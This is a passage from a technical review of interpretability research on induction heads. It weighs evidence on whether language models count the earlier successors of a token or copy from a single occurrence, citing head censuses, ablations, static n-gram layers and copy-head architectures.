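| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | ICLR Blogposts |
| Three directions that contain the grid pattern | 0.70 | Ransome |
| The same directions and 32 "copy heads" | 0.20 | Ransome |

Arditi argues that the grid pattern is a by-product of previous-token heads. The preceding word in a random walk is always a neighbour, so, averaged over many visits, a word's vector contains the word itself plus a blend of its neighbours. To test this, Arditi took 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. This one step produced the grid pattern. In Llama, ablating the top 32 induction heads left the pattern intact, while ablating the top 32 previous-token heads disrupted it.

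Ransome found that the pattern still matters for prediction. Removing the three directions that contain most of it reduced accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, while removing three random directions made no difference. Removing these directions and ablating the top two copy heads together had a larger effect than doing either alone, so the directions seem to contain information that those two heads don't supply. The test used only one selection and placement of words, and it doesn't show whether that information describes the whole grid or only local transitions.

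Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (May 2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to decide between the two accounts by mixing walks on a grid with walks on a 16-word ring. They conclude that both mechanisms operate in parallel. Part of their evidence is that the model needs more context to predict the grid well when more of the text comes from the ring. A copying head would also need more context, because such text contains fewer grid transitions.

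Their fitted model also starts with a stronger bias against the grid than against the ring, which they attribute to the grid's greater complexity (24 connections versus 16). With only two graphs, any other difference between the graphs could produce the same result. For example, a walk returns to the same word after two steps half the time on the ring but one third of the time on the grid, so an induction head has matches to copy from sooner on the ring.

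Other results are harder to explain by copying alone. When the grid and ring used the same 16 words and each supplied half the text, the researchers could recover both shapes from separate directions in the model's internal vectors. They argue that an induction circuit would produce a single blend of the two.

They also took the vector at the last position from a run on one graph and inserted it into a run on the other. In late layers, this transferred the model's preference for the first graph almost completely and even raised the probability of transitions that had never occurred in the second run's text. However, the inserted vector came from a run in which those transitions could have occurred, and by a late layer it may already have contained the output of that run's induction heads. The transfer therefore shows that the information affects the prediction, but not how the model computed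 it.

Even if Llama's probabilities matched the transition counts exactly, this would not prove Llama has counting heads, because the pooling circuit in Gibson and colleagues' toy models can produce similar estimates.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Each state in a Markov chain is a single token, whereas in language the continuation of a token may be a word or name that spans several tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate heads for copying tokens and for copying whole words in models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

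To find heads that carry more than the next token, the researchers gave a model a random sequence followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They then repeated the random sequence and the word's first token. In a second run, they replaced the first half with other tokens, so that there was nothing to copy. They inserted one head's output from the first run into the second, at the position just before the repeated "w", and measured the effect on the probability of "ax". The next token at that position is "w", so a head that raises the probability of "ax" must carry more than the next token. To find token-copying heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

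The top-ranked token-copying heads and the top-ranked word-copying heads overlapped little. In Llama-2-7B, token-copying heads mostly attended to the next token, as ordinary induction heads do, while word-copying heads, which the paper calls concept induction heads, mostly attended to the last token of the next word. Some heads did both.

The researchers then ablated each group on tasks with lists of ten words, replacing the heads' outputs with their average values. Ablating word-copying heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but had little effect on verbatim copying. Ablating token-copying heads impaired the copying of nonsense sequences, but the model could still translate. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since it could copy them by either route. Ablating the token-copying heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B.

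With 32 token-copying heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it had previously copied word for word, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a more compact expression with nearly the same meaning.

The experiments gave each word only one earlier continuation, so they don't show whether either kind of head counts, but they do affect where to look for counting. If "Dr" appears several times earlier in the hospital report and the surnames span several tokens, a word-copying head would attend to the last token of each surname. Measuring attention only to the token directly after "Dr" would miss most of what the head does. The repeated-token test could miss the head altogether. Feucht and colleagues report word-copying heads with scores of up to 0.20 on a version of that test, below the 0.3 threshold that *Copy-Paste Language Models* uses to identify induction heads.

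## What heads attend to in ordinary prose

Random tokens and word grids give a head little to attend to except repeats. A novel also has grammar, dialogue and a plot, and most words in it are not followed by the same word as last time. The measurement that bears most directly on counting and copying in such text is in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, a November 2026 preprint by Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. Oskin wanted existing models to read documents longer than their training allowed for, and as groundwork he surveyed what all 1,024 heads of one model, Mistral-7B, attend to in fiction.

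### A census of 1,024 heads

Oskin took 100 stretches of 2,048 tokens from four Project Gutenberg novels and recorded each head's attention from 102,400 positions. He first set aside the attention sinks, tokens that receive attention when a head has nothing to contribute. These are mainly the beginning-of-sequence token, the first 64 positions and newlines, and they take about 60 percent of all attention. He then sorted the remaining attention by where it went.

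| Where the attention lands | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and brackets | 5.8% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| The token after the last occurrence of the current token | 1.7% |
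| The same, matching on a mid-layer vector instead of the token | 1.7% |

The low figure of 1.7 percent for the ordinary induction target is not evidence against counting, because that category includes only the token after the last occurrence of A. If A has had four successors and a head weights them equally, a quarter of its attention falls in this category. The other three quarters fall under nearby tokens or distant words, depending on distance.

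An average over 1,024 heads also hides heads that specialize. L18H0 (head 0 of layer 18) puts about half of its attention on tokens that follow any earlier occurrence of the current token, and L18H2 puts about 31 percent there.

The sinks in Mistral might also supply pseudo-counts, as the beginning-of-sequence token does in the Markov-chain constructions. If so, their share of attention would fall as the current token recurs. Oskin reports that share only by layer, ranging from 84 percent in layer 2 to 35–39 percent in layers 0 and 13, so we can't tell from his figures whether it falls with recurrence.

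### Which occurrence the reader heads favour

To test whether attention to distant words helps predict the next token, Oskin selected sixteen heads that read from earlier occurrences of the current token, and called them reader heads. He turned them into a simple rule that finds the earlier occurrence they attend to and copies what followed it. He then replaced the heads' choice of occurrence with other selection methods and kept the copying step the same.

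Oskin starts from a fixed predictor that uses only the words of the text, without attention. The score is how often its guess is the token to which Mistral assigns the highest probability, and the gain is the number of percentage points by which a copying rule raises this score. He selected heads on one half of the novels and tested them on the other half (direction A), then swapped the halves (direction B), so that heads were never tested on the text used to select them. Each test covers more than 230,000 positions. Thirteen of the sixteen heads were the same both times, all in layers 15 to 22.

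| How the rule chooses the occurrence to copy from | Gain, direction A | Gain, direction B |
|---|---|---|
| The sixteen reader heads' attention | +1.56 | +1.60 |
| Best of four text-only rules | at most +0.96 | at most +0.96 |
| Latest occurrence | +0.59 | +0.74 |
| Occurrence with the most frequent successor | +0.16 | +0.62 |
| Random occurrence | +0.30 | +0.49 |

The four text-only rules, including one that takes the occurrence with the longest match and one that uses a learned similarity over the previous eight tokens, score within about a tenth of a point of each other. The heads add 0.90 and 0.94 points to the best of these rules. This is more than the difference between the rows, so the text rules must also catch some tokens that the heads' rule misses.

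A counting head would rank the most frequent successor first. Copying that successor gains less than copying the latest one in both directions. Compared with copying from a random occurrence, it gains less in direction A and more in direction B. Because the effect is so small and unstable, a majority vote over one-token matches probably explains little of what the reader heads contribute.

Latest-occurrence copying does better but still recovers less than half of the heads' gain. Taken together, the sixteen heads neither always favour the latest occurrence nor divide their attention exactly evenly. If they always favoured the latest occurrence, the first and third rows would be the same. If they divided their attention exactly evenly, the occurrence with the most attention would be arbitrary, and the gain should be close to that of a random choice.

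This doesn't show that any of the heads copies from a single place. The rule uses one occurrence and ignores the rest of the attention pattern. A head with weights of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 on four successors leads to the same guess as one with 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, although the first is nearly counting. The rule also pools sixteen heads, some of which might count while others copy from a single place.

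The score is also unfavourable to counting, because agreement on the single most probable token ignores the probabilities of the less frequent successors.

### Is the token route a count?

Feucht and colleagues separated heads that copy tokens from heads that copy whole words. Oskin describes the token route as a count of "which token followed the current token before and how often", and argues that a count made from the text alone reproduces it. He adds that the reader heads contribute a choice that a count cannot make.

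The second claim fits his numbers better than the first. For the first, he cites the partial success of the latest-occurrence rule and the similar scores of the four text-only rules, but each of these rules copies from a single occurrence without counting. The rule that uses frequencies recovers a tenth of the heads' gain in direction A and about two fifths in direction B.

The two claims could both hold if the baseline already counts. Oskin introduces the reader heads as forecasting beyond what "a count of earlier occurrences already gives". If the fixed predictor includes such a count, whatever counting can predict is attributed to that predictor, and the row for the most frequent successor measures only what remains. Mistral could then depend on frequencies for many easy repeats and on selection for the harder ones. However, Oskin ablated no heads, and a count that predicts the same tokens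 as a group of heads is weak evidence that the heads compute a count.

### When the heads and the longest match disagree

When the longest-match rule makes a guess, the heads pick the same occurrence as the rule about half the time (44 percent in direction A, 51 percent in direction B). The informative cases are those where they differ and the heads are right, which make up about a tenth of the guesses (4,531 in one direction and 2,614 in the other).

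In roughly four out of five of them, the occurrence that the heads favour matches the current token but not the token before it. In one of Oskin's examples, the passage has reached "to pay the", and the heads attend to "to tell the", followed by "coach", in a chariot scene just before. In another, the passage has reached "said the", and they attend to "said my convict to the", followed by "sergeant", several hundred tokens earlier. He concludes that the heads select occurrences by content, such as the same scene or person, which a rule based on matching words cannot detect.

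Partial matching may explain some of this. In "to pay the" and "to tell the", the words just before "the" differ, but the words two places back match. A rule that stops at the first mismatch ignores that match, while D'Angelo and colleagues' construction gives it weight. Oskin also points out that the cases are biased by how they were selected, since the two methods are most likely to disagree where little text overlaps. He didn't measure how often a randomly chosen occurrence would share no preceding token, though for a word such as "the" it would presumably be most of the time.

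The favoured occurrence is the latest one in 40 percent of these cases in direction A and 35 percent in direction B. So the heads usually favour an older occurrence, but recency may still matter, since a random choice among ten earlier occurrences would pick the latest only 10 percent of the time. The median distance back is 72 tokens in one direction and 127 in the other, and in a tenth of the cases the distance is more than about 700 and 870 tokens respectively.

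Attention can apparently select a passage by meaning only at short range, and needs a literal match to find a distant one. In a separate test, Oskin planted a fact in a long document, along with three similar facts as decoys, and then asked about it. When the question repeated the key word, Mistral answered correctly about nine times in ten, even with the fact 32,000 tokens back. When the question described the fact without sharing any content words, the model did as well at a distance of a thousand tokens but almost always failed at 32,000.

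These results all come from a single-author preprint whose main subject is serving long documents. The census covers only one model and one genre. The novels are old and freely available, so Mistral may have been trained on them and could complete some passages from memory. A different rule might work better on text with more verbatim repetition, such as program code or legal documents.

### Longer matches get more attention

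The census gives firmer evidence on match length. For each pair of a current position and an earlier one, Oskin counted how many consecutive tokens just before the earlier position match the end of the current context, and called this number m. A token that follows an earlier copy of only the current token has m = 1, and one that follows an earlier copy of the last two tokens has m = 2. He then divided the attention that the earlier position receives by the head's average attention at that distance. This ratio, called lift, is 1 when the head has no preference.

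| Head | Lift at m = 1 | Lift at m = 2 | Lift at m ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 heads, weighted by attention | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
| L18H0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| L18H2 | 15.9 | 79.7 | 86.1 |
| L20H6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
| L15H21 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 7.5 |

Of the 107 heads with a lift of at least 3 for a one-token match, 101 have at least 1.5 times as much lift for longer matches. All thirteen reader heads selected in both directions also favour longer matches. Oskin connects this to the theory of D'Angelo and colleagues, in which attention grows exponentially with overlap.

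The table supports this only up to two tokens. The second matching token multiplies L18H0's lift by 8.5. If the third did the same, the lift would reach about 1,500, but it falls slightly instead. L18H2 and the pooled heads also gain little from a third token. D'Angelo and colleagues allow each position in the context its own score, so a score near zero for the third token back would fit these results. The earlier heads may pass on only two tokens of context, or a two-token match may already attract most of the attention available to it.

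The lifts are averages over many positions, but suppose that L18H0's factor of 8.5 holds within a single one. With one two-token match and three one-token matches, the longer match would take 74 percent of the attention that the four share, which is close to selective copying. With the pooled factor of 2.2, it would take 43 percent. Even a strong preference has less effect when the word is common. If "the" has occurred 60 times and six of those occurrences also match on the word before, the six would take only about half of the attention that the 60 share.

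The lifts don't show how a head divides its attention among matches of equal length. They also can't show a recency effect, because dividing by the average at each distance removes any general preference for recent tokens.

Four of the thirteen heads, including L15H21, aren't induction heads in the strict sense, because they attend more to the earlier occurrence than to the token after it. L15H21's lift at the earlier occurrence is 100 when two tokens match. The vector there cannot contain the next token, because information in these models only moves forward through the text. Oskin's rule looks up the next token separately, but in Mistral some other component would have to do this.

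### Short and long matches in GPT-2

Two heads of GPT-2 small also differ on real text in the length of match they respond to. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) broke a layer's output into many components, called features, and examined which ones each head produces. The features of head 5.1 mostly responded when at least two tokens matched, while those of head 5.5 responded to shorter matches. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* earlier examined a two-layer model in which, according to Kissane and colleagues, both induction heads respond to long matches.

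The researchers compared heads 5.1 and 5.5 on passages from the kind of text GPT-2 was trained on. In each passage, the last two tokens had appeared together earlier, and the researchers replaced one token so that only a one-token match remained. Head 5.1's average attention to the token after the earlier match fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

The drop in attention from 0.55 to 0.05 gives a rough estimate of how much a matching second token adds to the attention score. The ratio of the target's softmax weight to all other weights combined falls from about 1.2 to about 1/19, a factor of about 23. This corresponds to a score bonus of about 3.1, if the averages represent a typical case and the other scores stay the same. Head 5.1 therefore ignores most one-token matches. It might still count over two-token matches, but Kissane and colleagues measured attention to one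 target at a time and did not compare several continuations.

A smaller result from the same paper comes closer to that comparison. In a two-layer model, the researchers found a feature that predicts "board" when the current token has been followed by "board" before. They searched a million tokens for places where it should have been active but wasn't, and found 68. Often another continuation was a better prediction. In one list of program commands, "on" is followed by a new word on each line, such as "Challenge" or "Offer", and each new word appears twice on its line. The second time, the best guess is the word from a few tokens earlier, whatever followed "on" in previous lines. A counting head would still give "Board" some weight here, though perhaps too little to activate the feature. The feature's inactivity suggests selection or recency, but two printed examples are weak evidence.

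### Attention to two earlier copies of a story

*Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) reports attention over more than one earlier occurrence. The researchers took passages from transcripts of spoken stories, repeated each one without a break, and compared GPT-2 small's predictions with those of 100 people. The repetition was therefore artificial, although the text itself was natural. They had fine-tuned the model on other stories so that it read whole words.

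One passage of 65 words appeared three times. During the third presentation, two heads in layer 6 attended to the matching places in both earlier copies, 64 and 129 words back. This rules out strict latest-occurrence copying for these heads on this passage, since a head that copied that way would have attended only to the nearer copy. Match length can't explain a preference between the copies, because both match over a long stretch except near the start of the passage. The published maps use a logarithmic scale, which makes small weights visible, and Vaidya and colleagues don't report how much attention each copy received, so it's unclear whether the heads divided their attention evenly.

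They then added a preference for recent words. The people had remembered the passages much less well than the model, so the researchers fitted an extra term in the attention scores that would make the model's accuracy more like theirs:

extra score for a word k positions back = α × k^(−exp(β))

Imposing a recency preference that imitates human memory on layer 6, with separate α and β values for each head, raised GPT-2's perplexity on new, non-repeating stories by more than 40 percent. The same change raised it by roughly 10 percent in the earliest and latest layers. GPT-2 evidently benefits from a weaker recency preference. However, the change affected all twelve heads in the layer and moved attention onto the current word, so the increase may have little to do with how induction heads weigh several matches.

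### Measures too coarse to separate the rules

Broader surveys of heads on natural text have mostly used measures that cannot distinguish counting from copying. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient (2024)* classifies the tokens that each head responds to, and labels a token as induction if it completes a sequence of n tokens that appeared earlier in the context. The token qualifies whether it followed the latest occurrence of the preceding tokens, was their most frequent continuation, or followed only one of many occurrences.

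Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write short Python programs that imitate each head's attention on simple children's stories. Such a program could in principle contain an explicit counting rule. Hayes et al. scored each program by its overlap with the head's real attention. To compute the overlap, they took the smaller of the real and predicted weights for each pair of tokens, added these up, and divided by the sum of the larger weights. For Llama-3B, the best programs averaged 79 percent overlap. Many of the programs that fit GPT-2's heads predict attention mainly to the first token.

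Overlap depends only weakly on how a program divides the attention that doesn't go to the first token. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.05 on each of four successors. A program that attends only to the first token scores 67 percent. One that puts 0.8 on the first token and 0.2 on the latest successor scores 74 percent, although it describes a counting head as one that copies from the latest occurrence.

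## Models with counting or copying built in

Attention maps and ablations describe a model after training, and on ordinary prose they rarely separate counting from copying. Researchers have also built one of these operations into a model by hand, trained it, and measured how much better it predicts text and which heads it no longer develops. If prediction improves, training alone had not taught the model everything the operation provides. If the model also develops fewer induction heads, the operation probably does part of what those heads would have done.

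### A layer that weights every exact match equally

After finding n-gram heads in transformers trained on automata, Akyürek and colleagues wrote the same attention pattern into a fixed layer, which they call a static n-gram head. For matches on the last n tokens, the weight from position i to an earlier position j is

A(n)_ij = 1/M if the n tokens just before j are the same as the n tokens ending at i, and 0 otherwise

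Here M is the number of earlier positions that meet the condition, so all exact matches share the attention evenly. If there are none, every weight is zero. Training cannot change this pattern. It only adjusts two matrices, W₁ and W₂, that determine what the layer does with the average:

output at i = W₁ h_i + W₂ × the sum over j of A(n)_ij h_j

where h_i is the vector at position i in the layer below.

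With n = 1, this layer gives each of the four successors in the running example a quarter of the weight, as the counting rule does. For language modelling, the researchers stacked three such layers, with n = 1, 2 and 3. At "the surgeon, Dr" in the hospital report, the first layer averages over all four earlier names, while the third matches "surgeon", the comma and "Dr" and returns only Chen. The stack both counts over short matches and does something close to selective copying, and later layers can learn which to use.

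They trained models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a large collection of cleaned text. In each model, one stack of n-gram layers replaced the second layer and another replaced the second-to-last. A small feed-forward network followed each n-gram layer, and each stack had as many parameters as an ordinary transformer layer. They tested a Llama-style transformer as well as RetNet and GLA, two architectures that carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back over all of it.

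| Model | Perplexity without n-gram layers | With n-gram layers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 16.55 | 15.86 | 4.2% |
| GLA, one-token matches only | 15.65 | 15.54 | 0.7% |
| GLA, matches of one, two and three tokens | 15.65 | 15.24 | 2.6% |
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 | 6.7% |

The transformer gained the most, 1.14 points, although it can learn such heads more easily than the other architectures. Induction heads form in far smaller transformers, so this one presumably had some. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that current models are not good at learning n-gram heads from text, particularly at this size.

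There are other possible reasons. A static layer works from the first training step and finds exact matches at any distance, while learned heads, like those in Oskin's census of Mistral, spend much of their attention elsewhere. The plain transformer also had the worst perplexity of the three before the n-gram layers were added, and even with them it stayed slightly behind the unmodified GLA. The researchers do not report whether the transformer stopped forming its own induction heads once it had static ones, so it is unclear whether the new layers replaced the work of learned heads or added to it.

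The table gives one figure per model, with no estimate of how much results vary between training runs. *Copy-Paste Language Models* reports a standard deviation of only 0.02 to 0.04 perplexity points between runs of 135-million-parameter models. If the variation here is similar, chance cannot explain the larger gains.

### When the average has one member

None of this shows that counting helps. If the context contains only one match, M is 1 and taking the uniform average is the same as copying. This is probably the usual case with three-token matches.

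When all the n-gram layers in GLA matched only one token, the gain was 0.11 points instead of 0.41, with the same number of layers and parameters. This suggests that nearly three quarters of the gain depended on matching two or three tokens, where matches are few and counting and copying mostly agree. One-token matching, where they differ most, added little, but GLA may already have learned to do it by itself. The group did not run this comparison on the transformer.

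Akyürek and colleagues do not report a control layer that puts all its weight on the latest match. One line of the published code divides each row of matches by their number, and the control would instead keep only the last match in the row. If perplexity improved just as much, the uniform average would be unnecessary, and if it improved less, the difference would measure what the older matches add. They mention a layer that Arora and colleagues proposed at about the same time, which also attends to one-token matches but learns how to weight them. Comparing that layer with the uniform one on text would also have been informative, but Akyürek and colleagues include only the uniform version in their language-modelling experiments.

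There is also no known later run of the control. *ROSA-Tuning* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a retrieval module that works alongside ordinary attention in pretrained models. The module finds relevant positions in a long context by suffix matching, which compares the end of the current sequence with earlier text. The aim is to reach further back with little computation, which is a different problem from how to combine several matches.

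Even the uniform layer counts only loosely, because it averages vectors rather than tokens. In the second layer, the vector at a successor mostly encodes which token it is. By the second-to-last layer, the vector also encodes earlier context and the model's predictions about what comes next, so two occurrences of the same successor can contribute quite different vectors to the average.

### Counts weighted by similarity

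In *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models* (2024), Kim, Mantena and colleagues added a hand-engineered induction head to an n-gram model, which has no attention heads. The induction head searches the input for earlier contexts resembling the current one. The researchers wanted people to be able to trace each prediction to the passages behind it. A later version, *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (2025), combines exact n-gram matching with fuzzy matching, in which a neural network scores how similar two contexts are.

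The fuzzy head still counts, but in fractions:

share of token w = total similarity of the earlier contexts followed by w / total similarity of all the earlier contexts

Suppose the contexts before B, C, B and D in the running example have invented similarities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 to the current one. The similarities sum to 0.5 for B, 0.9 for C and 0.2 for D, so their shares are 0.31, 0.56 and 0.13. The estimator of D'Angelo and colleagues also adds up weighted counts, but its weights depend on how many tokens match rather than on a learned similarity.

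The method becomes strict counting when all the contexts are equally similar to the current one, and selective copying when one is much more similar than the rest. It favors recent text only when recent passages happen to resemble the current one more.

Kim and colleagues compare the next-token accuracy of fuzzy and exact matching. This tests which earlier contexts should qualify as matches, but not whether a model should add up the tokens that followed them, because the head does so in either case. Scoring only the top guess also puts counting at a disadvantage, as in Oskin's comparison.

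### A copy head next to the output layer

In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026), Nathan Godey and Yoav Artzi of Cornell University add a second output beside the ordinary output layer, which produces the logits. This second output, a copy head, predicts by pointing at earlier positions. It works in three steps:

1. The model computes a query from its final vector at the current position and a key from the final vector at every position so far. A softmax over their dot products gives each position τ a weight α(τ).
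2. The head adds up the weights of all positions that hold the same token, so p_copy(v) is the sum of α(τ) over the positions where v appears.
3. The model mixes the two predictions: p(v) = (1 − λ) × p_ordinary(v) + λ × p_copy(v).

The mixing weight λ is c × (1 − s), where c is the probability that the ordinary output layer assigns to a special "copy" token, and s is the weight that the copy head puts on a sink, a dummy position that represents having nothing worth copying. A larger s therefore reduces copying.

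The copy head could also count. If it gave the four successors in the running example equal weights, step 2 would produce 0.50 for B and 0.25 each for C and D. With λ = 0.8 and almost no probability from the ordinary output, the final probabilities would be 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20. B would still be twice as likely as C, whatever the size of the vocabulary. When an ordinary induction head adds its shares to the logits, the exponential distorts them. The copy head avoids this distortion by adding probabilities directly.

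It could equally well learn to put all its weight on D. Godey and Artzi do not report how it divides weight among several occurrences, but they find that the average distance it points back grows almost linearly with position in the document. In one model, this distance exceeds 2,000 tokens at position 16,000, whereas equal weights on matches scattered evenly through the document would give about 8,000. A head that always copied from the latest occurrence could also reach far back, because rare words have long gaps between uses, so the distance is consistent with more than one rule.

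### The comparison at 1.7 billion parameters

Godey and Artzi trained pairs of models, with and without the copy head, on 200 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. About 60 percent of its tokens have already appeared in their 4,000-token context. The largest models have 1.7 billion parameters and come in three types. One uses full attention, one limits each layer to a sliding window of 256 tokens, and a hybrid alternates the two kinds of layer.

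| Attention | Perplexity, ordinary | Ordinary plus neural cache | With copy head | Average benchmark accuracy, ordinary | With copy head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9.17 | 9.17 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Hybrid | 9.20 | 9.20 | 9.06 | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Sliding window | 9.65 | 9.63 | 9.24 | 61.6% | 62.5% |

The full-attention model's perplexity fell by about 1 percent. Static n-gram layers lowered a smaller transformer's perplexity by 6.7 percent, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the models, training data and test text all differ. Among the seven benchmarks, the copy head helped most on LAMBADA, where it raised accuracy by 2.5 to 4 points. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and that word has often appeared earlier in the passage.

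The neural cache in the table is the method of Grave and colleagues, which finds matches by comparing the network's internal states. Godey and Artzi added it to the ordinary models after training and tuned its influence, and the best setting gave it almost none.

The cache probably failed more because it has to match vectors that were never trained for matching than because a trained transformer already extracts everything a cache could add. The sliding-window model also gained almost nothing from the cache, although its layers cannot look directly at most of the text that the cache can reach. The copy head, which reaches all of that text too, lowered the same model's perplexity by 0.41.

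### Better training or a missing operation

Most of the copy head's benefit seems to come from its effect on training. In a model with 135 million parameters, the ordinary output layer turns a vector of 576 numbers into scores for 49,152 tokens. During training, the error signal passes back through this narrow layer and loses more than 99 percent of its size. The copy head compares the vector with the positions in the text, which are far fewer than the vocabulary's tokens, and passes back up to 85 percent of the signal early in a sequence.

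Godey and Artzi tested this explanation in two ways. They first kept the copy head but blocked its error signal from reaching the rest of the network, which cut the improvement in loss from 0.031 to 0.008 nats per token. They then trained models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 entries is small enough that the output layer doesn't compress anything. The copy head brought these models no gain, although they used it about as much as before.

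Better perplexity with the copy head is therefore weak evidence that ordinary transformers cannot copy or count well enough. That explanation does not apply to the static n-gram layers, which sit inside the network and leave the route through the output layer unchanged.

Another variant bears more directly on counting. Here a single softmax covers both the vocabulary and the earlier positions:

p(v) = [e^(ordinary score of v) + sum of e^(copy score of τ) over positions τ that hold v] / total

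Suppose the successors of A all have copy score s and other positions have negligible weight. Dividing the top and bottom by e^s gives

p(v) = (N_v + α_v) / (N + Σα), with α_v = e^(ordinary score of v − s)

N_v is the number of times v has followed A, and N is the sum of these counts over all v. This is the Bayes formula from the Markov-chain tasks, except that the ordinary output layer supplies the pseudo-counts, so words to which that layer gives higher probability get larger ones. The influence of the context grows with N.

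In practice, this variant performed no better. At 135 million parameters with full attention, its perplexity was 15.88, compared with 15.87 for the copy head without a sink and 15.85 with one. These differences are within the variation between runs. The ordinary copy head may get the same benefit by learning to copy more when there are more matches. Or perhaps neither version learned to count, since the formula applies only if the matches have equal scores.

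### Four induction heads instead of thirteen

To see whether the copy head had replaced induction heads, Godey and Artzi ran the repeated-token test on the 1.7-billion-parameter models, which have 768 heads each. On sequences of 64 random tokens followed by a repeat, the models with a copy head had 4 heads that passed, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Often a single head did most of the remaining induction. The models with a copy head were also better at the task. On 1,024 random tokens followed by a repeat, the ordinary full-attention model predicted the second half worse than a uniform guess would, while the full-attention model with a copy head was nearly perfect.

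Taken at face value, a pointer to earlier tokens can take over the work of about 70 percent of the heads that pass this test. The copy head can only produce tokens that already appear in the text, but the heads it replaces do not necessarily copy from a single place. Because the copy head adds up weights over positions, it could replace counting heads as easily as copying heads, and the repeated-token test does not distinguish between the two.

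The number of heads above a threshold is also a poor measure of how much they contribute. One head with a score of 0.9 can contribute as much as several at 0.35, so part of the drop may occur because the contribution is concentrated in fewer heads. The test can miss word-copying heads, so the models with a copy head could have as many of those as the ordinary models.

The copy head can replace only the second step of the induction circuit. The rest of the network still has to perform the first step, most likely with previous-token heads.
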